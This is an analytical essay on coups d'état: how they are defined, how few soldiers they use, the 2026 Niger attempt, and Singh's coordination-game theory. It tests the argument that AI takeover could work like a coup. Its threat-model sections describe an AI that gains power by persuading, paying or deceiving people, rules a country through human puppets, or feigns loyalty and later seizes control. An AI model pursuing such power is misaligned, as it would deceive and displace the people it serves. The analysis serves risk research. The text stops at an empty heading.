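# Coups d'état as evidence that seizing a state needs few forces

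## What a coup is and what it is said to show about AI takeover

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting government. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempts in 94 countries, or seven to eight a year.

Coup plotters are often far outnumbered. A government with an army of several hundred thousand may lose power overnight to a few thousand soldiers or fewer. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" (units of several hundred soldiers, sometimes a thousand) where the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in. In such cases most of the army never fights for the government.

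Some writers on AI risk worry about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. They reason that if a few battalions can take a state without beating its army, perhaps an AI could also take power without the war between machines and armies that many people picture. This inference takes several steps, and it helps to define a coup exactly before going through them.

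### Which events count as coups

Powell and Thyne compared the definitions in 14 earlier studies and found that they disagreed about who can stage a coup and by what means. Their own definition has three parts:

- The target is the chief executive. Forcing out a cabinet is not enough, so they leave out Argentina in 1959, where the military made President Frondizi's ministers resign but he stayed in office.
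- The perpetrators belong to the state. They may be soldiers, police or civilian members of the government.
- The attempt is illegal and overt. Plots and rumours do not count, partly because governments have a motive to invent them as an excuse for repression. Nobody has to die, and most coups are bloodless.

Powell and Thyne applied these tests to 1,259 alleged coups from the earlier studies and kept 450, then added seven that the studies had missed. Many of the events they excluded were real upheavals of other kinds. The table gives one example of each kind, all from their article.

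| Event | How it differs from a coup | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revolution | Large numbers of ordinary people drive it from outside the state | Student protests and riots in South Korea in 1960 led to President Rhee's resignation |
| Civil war | An armed movement outside the government fights it | The FMLN guerrillas launched a major offensive in El Salvador in 1981, and no part of the government helped them |
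| Mutiny | Soldiers or police defy their officers but leave the head of government alone | Nepalese police revolted over bad food rations |
| Invasion | A foreign army does the main work | Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979 |
| Self-coup | The leader already holds office and illegally seizes more power | Syria's premier Khaled el-Azm took office lawfully in 1962, then dissolved parliament and reached for powers beyond the constitution |

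Some cases are hard to classify. Powell and Thyne count the 1953 overthrow of Iran's government as a coup, although the CIA backed it, because Iranians carried it out. They also count the 1958 killing of Iraq's King Faisal II, which resulted from a conspiracy within the state, but not the 1994 killing of Rwanda's President Habyarimana, which they attribute to people outside the government.

The distinction between coups and self-coups matters most for what follows, because writers on AI often ignore it. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2025), *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson treats the self-coup, which he calls an "executive coup", as one of two main types of coup. His example is Venezuela, which was a democracy in the mid-20th century and which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020, though the change did not happen on any single day. A forum post, *The easiest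 pathway to control is through executive power*, goes further and complains that people imagine tanks in the streets when modern seizures of power tend to be quasi-legal and often popular. That may well be right about how democracies die, but Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their candidate cases, so their figures cover attempts to oust a leader and do not measure how often leaders succeed in entrenching themselves.

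The other definition in wide use comes from Naunihal Singh, a political scientist whose book *Seizing Power* (2014) explains coups with game theory. Kenneth Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016) reproduces it at length. Singh defines a coup attempt as an explicit action that involves some part of the state's military, police or security forces and aims to overthrow the government. Much like Powell and Thyne, he excludes conspiracies that never come to action, mercenary attacks, popular protests, lone assassins, and mutinies over matters like unpaid wages. Like them, he sets no minimum number of deaths.

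Singh differs from Powell and Thyne over attempts begun by civilians. He requires some armed body of the state to take part from the start, while they also count attempts that civilian members of the government begin alone. They have good reason to include these, because the army often decides later whether to go along. A list of purely military attempts would leave out many of the cases in which it refused, making coups look easier than they are. Powell and Thyne cite Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia, whose 1962 attempt failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

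Both definitions place the plotters inside the state. The strategist Edward Luttwak made this central to his own definition in *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968). In a coup, he wrote, plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state apparatus and use it to cut the government off from the rest. By "state apparatus" he means all the working institutions of the state, including its ministries, police and army. On this view, plotters need control of the right part of the government's own forces rather than an army to match them.

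### When a coup counts as successful

Powell and Thyne call a coup successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. They still apply that rule in their current data, but clarify that the perpetrators' "agents" may hold power for them. When an attempt began in Niger on 29 August 2026, they listed it the same day and said they would record the outcome within a week. Singh similarly requires that the plotters displace the government for at least a week and that the new government be substantively different.

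The plotters who removed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 kept him from power for only three days, less than the required week, so Powell and Thyne list the Soviet coup as a failure. They admit that the one-week threshold is "somewhat arbitrary". The political scientist Rosemary O'Kane proposed counting a coup as successful if it installs a government that the conspirators chose. Powell and Thyne rejected this definition because it assumes that plotters want to choose the next government, and nobody can reliably know what they want. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for instance, the coup's leaders held elections and barred members of the military from running.

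A week is a sensible cut-off for compiling a list, but it means that a junta that collapses on its eighth day and one that rules for thirty years both count as successes. The number of successful coups therefore measures how often people take power. It carries almost no information about consolidation, the process of turning a seizure of the government into lasting control of the country.

### The claim that an AI would have to conquer the world

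The argument from coups is a reply to the optimistic view that an AI could not take over because it is software and has no body. On this view, to rule people against their will, an AI would have to overpower their armies and police and occupy the places where they live, while keeping its own hardware supplied with power and parts. Each of these is physical work on an enormous scale. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* makes this point with a joke about a villain who plots to take over the world but is too frail to do anything physical without a machine or an accomplice.

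The economics writer Noah Smith gives a more detailed version in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026). He considers an AI that wants humanity out of the way so that it can use the planet's resources, which he compares to what European settlers did to Native American civilization. To push humanity aside without endangering itself, the AI would need to control a fully automated production chain that included mining, refining, chip factories, data centres and robot factories. Smith thinks that robotics is still too rudimentary for this and that AI will depend on people to act for it in the physical world for years. He adds that hunting people down with an army of robots would be "fairly hard".

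Some optimists about AI risk argue that an AI unable to maintain itself would die out if it brought civilization down, while some humans would survive. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts the arguments of optimists and pessimists, lists this view and another that the Earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI to seize.

Smith is confident that AI will not conquer any territory in the near future, which would mean defeating the armed forces there and occupying it. But he has become much more worried about AI since 2023, chiefly because he thinks it could help a terrorist create and release engineered viruses.

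### The argument from coups

The reply is that conquest is the wrong model. Different writers supply different parts of it, and the whole argument runs as follows.

1. Small forces have often seized states.
2. They did so by changing expectations and winning defections, not by defeating armies.
3. An AI could do the same.
4. Power seized this way can be kept.
5. Seizing one or a few states is enough to control humanity.

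Therefore an AI takeover need not resemble a conquest.

The argument is compatible with much of what the optimist says, including that an AI would need people. A general who stages a coup needs them too. He cannot run the power stations or guard the borders himself, but most of the people who did those jobs under the old government keep doing them under the new one. If an AI could come to power in the same way, it would inherit a working country with its workforce in place, and would not need to build automated mines and robot factories first. People's protection would then depend on their willingness to refuse, so the disagreement with the optimist would be more about obedience than physical strength.

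The first premise is about how many people take part in the opening action of a coup and how often so few have been enough. The second explains how so few could be enough. A defection here is a decision by someone the government relies on to join the plotters or just to stop obeying the government. Many others only acquiesce, which means they don't resist, whether they approve, are afraid, are confused or don't care. Singh's explanation, which Davidson finds fairly compelling, is that soldiers want to avoid bloodshed among themselves and so side with whoever they expect to win. Davidson tells Filan that a tenth of an army might therefore prevail even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, as long as they don't know this about one another.

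The third premise covers two different stories that are easily confused. In the first, the AI is the plotter. It wants power for its own ends and persuades, pays or deceives people until enough of them obey it. In the second, a person or small group is the plotter and relies on advanced AI in place of human supporters. This is an AI-enabled coup, the subject of Forethought's report. A head of state with an army of loyal machines would need to persuade far fewer people to defect, so the second story depends less on the history in premise 2 than the first does. Forethought also describes a case that combines the two, in which someone stages a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and the systems later take power for themselves.

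Premise 4 goes beyond anything in the seven-day rule. Forethought supports it with a prediction about automation. Rulers who could replace striking workers, and eventually even their own allies, with AI would have little to fear from the people who bring down ordinary dictators, and AI systems might go on pursuing a ruler's goals indefinitely. A historian would instead defend the premise by pointing to juntas and revolutionary governments that lasted.

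The fifth premise is about scale, since every coup on Powell and Thyne's list took place within one country while the others carried on. Forethought answers that rapid progress in AI might make one country so dominant that whoever seized it could in effect seize the world. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a less direct route, in which an AI first secretly rules a single country through human puppets, then uses it to build the robots it lacks. The post concedes that doing the same elsewhere would be harder, because a secret adviser might work in North Korea but the United States would require an elected puppet, and because the delay would give rival AIs time to take over other countries.

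The conclusion is only about what form an AI takeover could take, and leaves open how likely one is. Even this limited claim depends on all five premises. Without the fourth, an AI might hold a capital for only a week or two. If only the fifth were false, it might control one country permanently, but other countries would be alarmed and would still have their weapons.

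## How many soldiers coups have used

A force is small only in comparison with another force, so counting soldiers is not enough to check the claim that small forces have often seized states. People who remark on how few soldiers a coup needed may be thinking of any of three numbers.

- **The launching force** is the people who take part in the opening action. This number makes coups look easy.
- **The units that could have intervened in time** are those near enough and well enough armed to stop the plotters before the matter was settled. A brigade on a distant border usually isn't one of them.
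- **The people whose acquiescence the plotters needed** include most of the remaining soldiers and, by the next morning, the police and the civil service too.

A coup force can be a small fraction of the army and still outnumber the troops who oppose it. In an invented example, three battalions of 700 soldiers each, from an army of 300,000, move against the government. These 2,100 soldiers are 0.7 per cent of the army. The only troops near the capital who would fight for the government are a palace guard of 1,000, so the plotters outnumber their opponents by about two to one. The other 296,900 soldiers stay where they are, but the coup would probably fail if even a twentieth of them marched on the capital.

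A realistic size for a ruler's guard is 1,000. Luttwak (2016) writes in the preface to the revised edition of *Coup d'État* that rulers who fear coups always keep an inner force of at least several hundred, sometimes thousands, better equipped than the regular army. A launching force of a few hundred therefore has to avoid the guard, win it over or be made up of its members.

The table compares four attempts. The details for Morocco and South Korea come from Luttwak. Those for Niger come mainly from the Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu 2026), which covers the latest attempt.

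| Attempt | Launching force | Who could intervene in time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco, August 1972 | Four fighter jets fired on the king's airliner, and air force jets strafed it again after it landed | Loyal troops, who came to protect the king and went on to the rebels' air base | Failed |
| South Korea, 1979 | The Defense Security Command under General Chun Doo-hwan | No rival security organisation, because the government had merged all three into Chun's command two years earlier | Succeeded |
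| Niger, July 2023 | Members of the presidential guard and other soldiers, led by the guard's own commander | The rest of the armed forces, whose leading figures came over within about 24 hours | Succeeded |
| Niger, August 2026 | Probably several hundred soldiers | The presidential guard and a Russian force of 200 to 300 | Failed |

The Moroccan launching force was tiny, although Mohammad Oufkir, the man reportedly behind it, was the minister of defence and the most powerful person in the kingdom after the king. His rank did not help once the pilots had missed. In South Korea, Luttwak thinks the size of Chun's command mattered less than the lack of any competitor. Chun was a two-star general who bypassed every three-star and four-star officer in the army to make himself president. Luttwak is sure that this could not have happened if the country had had three separate security organisations.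 One case cannot prove that, but it does suggest that the relevant number is how many armed people could have stopped Chun that week.

Two of the four rows have no headcount. This is common, because there is no register of the soldiers who join a coup, and afterwards the winners like to claim wide support while surviving governments prefer to say that only a few malcontents took part. Powell and Thyne's list of coups does not give the number of participants, so it cannot show how small the forces that launched them were.

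### The evidence for "just a few battalions"

Forethought makes its statement about battalions twice, in the summary of its report and in the section on military AI. Both times, it uses the statement to argue that someone could stage a coup with military robots once they had replaced a fraction of the army, rather than most of it.

Neither passage names a coup or gives a number of soldiers. The second has a footnote, and the report's bibliography contains standard works, including Singh's *Seizing Power*, Powell and Thyne's article and a 2020 book on coup prevention by the political scientist Erica De Bruin. Powell and Thyne's article cannot support a claim about battalions, for the reason just given. Case histories can give limited support, since a few well-documented cases are enough to show that small launching forces have sometimes won. Showing that they have often won would require headcounts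 for a fair sample of attempts, including failures, because a small force that fails in its first hour is much less likely to become a famous example.

People who repeat the statement can easily leave out its condition, that the plotters could keep other forces out. Keeping them out is most of what a coup has to achieve, so the statement is close to a claim that small forces win when nobody stops them. The number of battalions does not explain how the plotters kept other forces away.

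Forethought acknowledges that militaries in mature democracies rarely even attempt coups, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. The precedents for seizing a state with a few battalions must therefore come mostly from other kinds of state. A general in a stable democracy might command just as many battalions but be unable to get any of them to join a coup.

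So the first premise holds in a weak form, since a coup launched by a small force can take a state. The claim that this often happens is based more on historians' general impression than on a count.

### How often people die

Slightly more than half of all coup attempts, including failed ones, involve no deaths, according to De Bruin's *Will there be blood?* (2019). A single death is enough for an attempt to count as fatal. This suggests that plotters don't usually win by defeating the army, since that would make most coups bloody.

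This is good evidence that coups are seldom battles between a small force and a large one, but weaker evidence that the forces launching them are small. A coup can also be bloodless because the whole high command supports it and nobody is left to defend the president.

De Bruin observes that earlier research explained why plotters want to avoid bloodshed but not why it happens anyway. She argues that the amount of violence varies with central features of the regime under attack. According to a summary of her article by Hamilton College (2019), where she teaches, it also varies with who the plotters and rulers are.

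Her later book adds that the way a ruler organises his forces matters. Many rulers set up presidential guards and militarised police outside the army's command, a form of coup-proofing (making coups harder). In *6+1 Questions* (2021), an interview on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, De Bruin explains that these rival forces make a coup less likely to succeed but more likely to grow into a civil war. There are then two armed sides, and neither takes orders from the other. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* describes one of her comparisons, between the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 and its coup of 1965, which became a civil war.

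Luttwak calls guns an "aid to persuasion" and says that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use them much. The Moroccan attempt fits this pattern, since it killed eight people and injured forty on the ground but still failed. But resistance may cause both the shooting and the failure, because plotters who already have everyone's consent don't need to shoot, and those who meet resistance have to shoot or give up.

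### Niger, 28–29 August 2026

A recent coup attempt in Niger illustrates all three numbers in one night. General Abdourahamane Tiani had commanded the presidential guard until July 2023, when he overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and promised to do better against jihadist insurgents. But deaths from terrorism rose by 94 per cent in 2024, to 930, according to figures that the Egmont Institute quotes.

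Most ordinary soldiers in Niger earn less than €150 a month, the Sahel expert Abdoulaye Sounaye told Cascais and Barry for *Niger's failed coup exposes cracks in the military* (2026). Another expert said that men at the front felt neglected compared with the presidential guard. There had been warnings before the August attempt. Soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied in 2025 over supplies and living conditions and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate, the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou writes in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). About a week before the attempt, an attack in the southern Dosso region reportedly killed at least 18 soldiers.

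Shooting began at the international airport in Niamey, the capital, around midnight or 1 a.m. Rebel soldiers seized Base 101, the military air base there, and took other soldiers hostage. Xinhua's *Niger : important arsenal découvert à la base 101 après la mutinerie* (2026) reports that the authorities later identified the rebels as members of a special reconnaissance brigade under the Special Operations Command. Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026) cites a Reuters report that troops from bases further away, in Ouallam, Téra and Dosso, also took part.

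Rebels also targeted the national television station and attacked the presidential palace, but the presidential guard drove them back from the palace. State television went off the air for just over an hour on Saturday morning and returned at about ten o'clock, according to Ehigiator's *Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace* (2026). The rebels made no public statement of any kind, according to eNCA's *Niger mutiny suppressed, but questions remain over junta's cohesion*, so soldiers elsewhere in the country who might have sympathised could not learn what the rebels wanted or who led them.

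The government called the episode a "spontaneous outburst" by undisciplined soldiers. Yvan Guichaoua, a conflict researcher whom RFI interviewed for *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026), thinks it was more likely an attempted coup, because the palace, the television station and the airport have been the classic targets of coups for decades. The Egmont Institute says both accounts may be right, since the soldiers may have changed their aims during the night. If they began by protesting, the episode is weaker evidence of what a planned coup of that size could do.

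The outcome was uncertain for most of Saturday. Guichaoua writes that it was unclear all day which side the Republican Guard would take, that there were rumours army units might defect, and that many people were waiting to see what happened. The rebels had called for reinforcements from outside the capital, but loyal forces stopped some on the road and others set out too late. Wassim Nasr of the Soufan Center, a think tank in New York, told Asadu that the rebels outnumbered the presidential guardsmen sent to retake the air base and that it was unclear who was in control.

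Then the government asked for help from the Africa Corps, a force of the Russian defence ministry with its Niger headquarters at the same airport. Asadu estimates its strength in the whole country at 200 to 300. The Russians joined the fighting on the ground and from the air, and their explosive drones hit the soldiers still holding out at the base, who surrendered. By late Saturday the government had retaken the capital. It had killed or arrested dozens of soldiers and paraded some of those arrested on television.

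State media described the rebels as "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", a phrase repeated in The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). Capital FM's *Russia says it helped to repel Niger attempted coup* noted that the authorities gave no exact number of participants or casualties. The best indication of the rebels' number is the list of weapons that the army said it found after retaking the base, which includes 34 armed pick-up trucks, two light armoured vehicles, 36 rocket launchers and 382 AK-47 rifles.

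Counting one rebel per rifle gives 382. This is crude, because some of the rifles may have come from the base's own stores, some rebels may have fought elsewhere in the city, and the army was keen to show how dangerous the rebels had been. But it agrees with "hundreds", and it allows a rough calculation:

- **Against the whole army:** Niger's armed forces number some tens of thousands. If the total is 20,000, then 382 rebels are 1.9 per cent of it. If it is 40,000, they are just under 1 per cent.
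- **Against the Russians:** 382 divided by 300 is about 1.3, and 382 divided by 200 is about 1.9. The rebels had between one and two men for every Russian in Niger, and they were fighting the presidential guard as well.

By the first measure, the rebels were a tiny minority attacking a whole army, but most of that army took no part. By the second measure, the fight was fairly even, and the rebels seem to have outnumbered their opponents at the air base before the Russians joined in. They did not outnumber the guard at the palace, which was well equipped and, Guichaoua thinks, too strong for them.

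The Senegalese governance expert Pape Ibrahima Kane says that the 200 or 300 Russians saved the government, and believes that Niger would otherwise have a new one. Cascais and Barry, more cautiously, think Russian help was probably decisive for the speed of the victory, but report that the presidential guard and other loyal forces were also heavily involved. The drones must also have helped more than a few extra rifles would have. Nasr suggests that it also mattered that the Russians were foreign, because it is "easier to go full-blown on repression when it's a foreign force". They had less reason to hesitate than Nigerien soldiers, who might be reluctant to kill one another.

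Niger's case supports the claim that a few hundred people can decide who rules a country of many millions, though here they decided in the government's favor. A small force on either side can be enough to determine the outcome when most of the army waits.

The comparison with 2023 supports the same point about numbers. Tiani's launching force included the guard that was supposed to protect the president, so the unit best placed to stop a coup at the palace was helping to carry it out. He also had time to gain support. The Egmont Institute writes that over about a day the plotters won over "big names" from across the security services. In 2026 the guard sided with the government, no big names came forward, and the government had hours to call in the Russians.

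The government seems to have been unsure afterwards who had been waiting for what. Arrests continued into September, and a regional security source quoted in allAfrica's *Niger* (2026) said that very many soldiers had been detained. On 11 September Tiani dismissed the head of the army, General Moussa Salaou Barmou, whom he had appointed after his own coup. Tiani gave no reason. A few days later DW's *Niger* (2026) relayed a report that Barmou was under house arrest.

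## Why expectations can decide a coup

While rebels and the presidential guard fought in Niamey in August 2026, most of Niger's soldiers stayed out of the fighting. Singh's theory is largely about soldiers like these, and it holds that they side with whoever they expect to win. If he is right, two coups with the same forces and grievances can end differently because the people involved expected different things of one another.

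### Three ways to explain who wins

Singh sets this theory against two older ones. The historian Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, describes all three.

- **Coups as battles.** The stronger or more skilful side wins. If this is right, firepower near the capital should predict the result, and colonels who command fighting units should make the best plotters.
- **Coups as elections.** Officers support the side they agree with, and the side with more supporters wins. Popular coups should succeed and unpopular ones should fail.
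- **Coups as coordination games.** In a coordination game, each person's best choice depends on what that person expects the others to choose. If coups work like this, one that most officers dislike can still succeed, as long as they expect it to.

Singh argues against the battle model on the grounds that both sides belong to the same army and hope to run the country afterwards. Neither wants a civil war, so the losing side usually surrenders or runs away. Orbach links the battle model chiefly with Luttwak, which is a little unfair because Luttwak called guns an aid to persuasion. Singh also argues against the election model, citing his interviews with Ghanaian officers, most of whom said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took.

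Strength and popularity still matter in Singh's model, but they work through expectations. An officer who hears that the rebels hold the armoury, or that the whole country hates the president, learns something about what other officers are likely to do. The three models are hard to tell apart in practice because people often expect the stronger or the more popular side to win.

### Common knowledge and "making a fact"

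Plotters have to convince each officer that the coup will succeed and that everyone else thinks it will, Singh said in a magazine interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019). The second task requires each officer to know that the others also got the plotters' message.

Game theorists call information common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. According to Good Authority, a political science site, Singh draws a good deal on the work of Michael Chwe, whose book *Rational Ritual* applies the idea to public ceremonies. Chwe thinks that people at a ceremony find it easier to act together because they can see that everyone else is watching too. A radio broadcast can do the same for an army. Officers who hear on national radio that the navy has joined the coup also learn that other officers have heard the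 news, which they wouldn't learn if each of them received it in a private letter.

In April 2019 the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó called on the armed forces to rise against President Nicolás Maduro, in a video he posted on Twitter at dawn. Singh thought Twitter was the wrong medium. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed*, he estimates that a viral tweet reaches 2 per cent of the population over five days, whereas everyone in the military hears a broadcast at once. Officers also had good reason not to follow Guaidó's account, since state intelligence might notice. Even an officer who saw the video couldn't tell how many of his colleagues had seen it, and the soldiers standing behind Guaidó were too junior to show that any general supported him. But a television broadcast might have failed too if the generals were firmly behind Maduro.

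Singh calls the purpose of such a broadcast "making a fact". Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, describes it as a bluff. The plotters persuade senior officers that most of the army has already joined them, and the officers then join too, which can make a false claim true by the end of the day. Plotters should therefore say "We've already won", according to a remark of Singh's that the Kellogg Institute quotes, rather than ask for help.

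The message also has to be clear and believable. Hugo Chávez's 1992 coup attempt in Venezuela had wide support, but Singh thinks it failed because the plotters garbled their message, according to the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Turkey's plotters got a statement on television in 2016, but Singh says in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that it lacked credibility because it was anonymous and the plotters had a newscaster read it.

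### A commander's choice

A hypothetical army has 1,000 companies of about 100 soldiers each. Twenty companies launch a coup, and a presidential guard of another twenty fights for the government. The commanders of the other 960 companies can each join the coup, back the government or wait. The table gives the value of each result to a commander.

| Choice | If the coup wins | If the government survives |
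|---|---|---|
| Join the coup | +2 | −8 |
| Back the government | −5 | 0 |
| Wait | −1 | −1 |

Joining a coup that fails is the worst outcome, since it may mean execution. Waiting carries a small penalty whichever side wins, because the winners will remember who didn't help.

Let q be the probability, in the commander's opinion, that the coup will win. On average, his choices are worth:

- **Joining:** 2q − 8(1 − q), which equals 10q − 8
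- **Backing the government:** −5q
- **Waiting:** −1

Joining is better than waiting if 10q − 8 > −1, so q must be above 0.7. Backing the government is better than waiting if −5q > −1, so q must be below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.7, he should wait. At q = 0.5, for instance, joining is worth −3, backing the government −2.5 and waiting −1.

So far this is an ordinary gamble. It becomes a coordination game because q depends on what the other commanders do. Suppose each of them thinks that his own company is too small to change the result. There are then three ways in which everyone's expectations can come true:

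- They all expect one another to back the government. That would put 980 companies against 20, so q is close to 0 and each of them does back it.
- They all expect one another to join. The 980 companies are now on the other side, q is close to 1 and each of them joins.
- They all expect one another to wait. The twenty rebel companies face a guard of equal size, q is about 0.5 and each of them waits.

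The soldiers, weapons and payoffs are the same in all three cases. In the last case, 4 per cent of the army decides who governs the country, and the rebels can win with 2 per cent.

Now suppose that everyone is waiting and the rebels announce on national radio that most of the army has joined them. One commander knows this is a lie, but he guesses that a quarter of the others will believe it. That would add about 240 companies to the coup, making 260 against 20. His estimate of q rises well above 0.7, so he joins even though he doesn't believe the broadcast. Every other sceptic can make the same calculation. If the lie had come in a private letter, he would have ignored it, because he would not have known whether anyone else had received one.

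Governments can use the same method. A president who appears on television unhurt, with his generals beside him, may push everyone's q below 0.2 at once. Niger's rebels stayed silent, which gave commanders elsewhere no reason to raise their q.

A coup can win even if most commanders would prefer it to fail. Suppose a commander thinks the coup is bad for the country, so joining a winning coup is worth −0.5 to him instead of +2. He would still rather join a winning coup than be caught waiting (−1) or fighting for the losers (−5), so he joins once q passes about 0.93. Between 0.2 and 0.93 he waits. An army full of such men could easily crush the coup, but it will do nothing as long as they think the plotters have a fair chance. The plotters can therefore win without these men's support if they create some doubt about the outcome and then beat the guard.

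This depends heavily on the penalty for waiting being small. If the penalty were 3 instead of 1, a commander with the original payoffs would never wait. He would back the government when q was below about 0.53 and join the coup above that. Expectations could still decide the outcome, but the rebels could no longer win with 2 per cent of the army while everyone else waited.

Loyalty also changes the result. Suppose an officer cares so much about defending an elected government that fighting for it and losing is worth only −1 to him, the same as waiting. He will then fight for it at any q below about 0.73. Officers in mature democracies may be closer to this case, and if so, a little doubt would not keep them in barracks.

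### What global games add

The example has three possible outcomes and gives no way to tell which one will happen. In 1993, the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced a solution called the global game, a coordination game in which people have slightly different private information. In a coup, each officer would have his own, slightly wrong estimate of how strong the government is.

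Some governments are so weak that they would fall even if no more officers joined the coup. An officer who thinks he is facing such a government joins whatever he expects his colleagues to do. An officer who thinks the government is slightly stronger isn't certain that it will fall, but he knows that colleagues who think it is weaker will join, so he joins too. Officers who think it is slightly stronger than he does then have a reason to join, and so on.

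A similar chain starts from the other end, with an officer who stays out because he thinks the government could survive even if everyone joined. A colleague who thinks the government is slightly weaker also stays out, because he expects officers like the first to do so. The two chains meet at a single level of government strength. Officers who think the government is weaker than this join, and the rest don't.

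Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, work out how strong a government must be to survive a coup when officers' estimates of its strength are almost exact. They measure that strength by the share of potential participants a coup needs to succeed. If someone gains b by joining a winning coup and loses k by joining a failed one, both compared with staying out, the coup succeeds when the share it needs is no more than b/(b + k).

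In the example above, joining a winning coup is 3 better than waiting and joining a failed one is 7 worse. The formula gives 3/10, so a coup that needs 30 per cent of the commanders should win and one that needs 40 per cent should fail. The model doesn't include the option of fighting for the government.

Global games therefore limit what bluffing can achieve. Expectations still decide the outcome, but the government's strength and the size of the rewards determine what people expect. There is a single outcome only if officers' private estimates are accurate enough compared with the information they all share. If the shared information is much better, several outcomes become possible again. This exception helps Singh's argument, because a convincing national broadcast is shared information of this kind.

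### Testing the model on real coups

Baker and colleagues fitted their model to a list of coups in about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021, compiled by the Cline Center at the University of Illinois. The list covers 839 cases, counting several coups in one country in one year as one case, and 376 of them succeeded. The list doesn't give the number of participants, so they estimated it roughly from the descriptions of each coup. They treated coups described as conspiracies as weak, with under a tenth of potential participants, and coups described as popular as strong, with over nine-tenths.

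None of the 198 weak attempts succeeded, compared with 71 of the 82 strong ones and 305 of the 559 in between. The zero is probably a product of the coding rather than evidence that small forces cannot seize states. The Cline Center lists conspiracies separately from successful coups, so a successful conspiracy could hardly appear in the data. The measure is also meant to capture everyone who ended up taking part, not just the force that launched the attempt. Baker and colleagues warn against reading it as a literal participation rate.

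Simulations with the model also tested what would have happened if potential participants had had more reliable information. In the 398 cases with enough data, the number of successful coups barely changed, from 173 to an average of 173.4. Coordination errors are coups that fail although nearly everyone joined, or succeed although hardly anyone did. They fell from 0.75 to 0.35 per cent of cases, or only from three coups to between one and two.

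The model is a weak test of Singh's theory because nobody in it can deliberately mislead anyone else. Everyone gets an honest, if inaccurate, estimate of the government's strength. Singh's plotters try to win by making other people's information worse, for instance by seizing a radio station and broadcasting lies.

Laboratory tests of global games have given mixed results. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Frank Heinemann that found only limited support for the theory's predictions, and a 2021 study by Helland and colleagues in which people's behaviour often fitted a simpler rule of thinking only a few steps ahead about what others will do. This is more of a problem for global games than for Singh, because global games rely on a very long chain of reasoning to produce a single answer, while thinking "the others have heard this and will probably join" takes only a step or two.

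### The evidence from rank

Singh's *Seizing Power* uses a list of 471 coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups. The list can't show what officers believed at the time, so Singh looked at the rank of the coup's leaders and how earlier coups in the same country had turned out, both of which should have affected those beliefs.

Singh divides coups into three levels. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead coups from the middle. Enlisted men and officers no higher than captain lead coups from the bottom. Singh expects generals to do best because they have the connections and authority to control what other officers hear and to make a coup look settled. Orbach reports that Singh did find that the chance of success rose with the leaders' rank.

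Of Singh's 471 attempts, 238 succeeded, and officers or men from the middle and bottom led 197, according to Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*. Their own list of 477 coups from 1950 to 2017 shows how large the gap can be, although they divide the leaders into two groups instead of three:

- **Elite officers** already belonged to the political leadership, for example as defence ministers, heads of the army or members of a ruling junta. They succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, or about 146 out of 191.
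- **Combat officers** were political outsiders, mostly from the middle and lower ranks. They succeeded in 29 per cent, or about 83 out of 286.

Albrecht and colleagues chose political position over rank because many armies have promoted so many officers that being a general means little. Rank can also miss a change in an officer's political position. Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel and an outsider when he led the coup of 1952. Two years later he was still a colonel, but he belonged to the junta and used that position to push aside General Naguib.

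These figures count against the simplest version of the battle model. If firepower decided coups, the colonels who command the fighting units should do at least as well as the men above them. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, similarly finds that success is highest for the actors with the least firepower. But Sutton objects that higher rank may bring more force. A general can give orders to several brigades at once and send the units he doesn't trust to the other end of the country.

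The election model can also explain the gap. Generals may act only after the other generals have agreed with them, in which case they don't need to bluff anyone. The gap therefore fits Singh's theory but isn't evidence for it over the election model.

His other measure, the results of past coups, has similar problems. Singh reasons that officers who have seen coups succeed expect the next one to succeed, while a history of failures makes them doubtful. Rabinowitz doubts that past failures matter much when a respected new leader comes along, since officers can blame those failures on the incompetence of earlier plotters. Some states may also be so weak that they fall to one coup after another, even if past coups don't affect officers' expectations. Sutton notes that Singh also ran his statistics with fixed effects, which compare each country with itself. This partly answers the objection by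 removing permanent differences between countries, but it doesn't remove a weakness that lasts for a decade and then passes.

### Seven coups in Ghana

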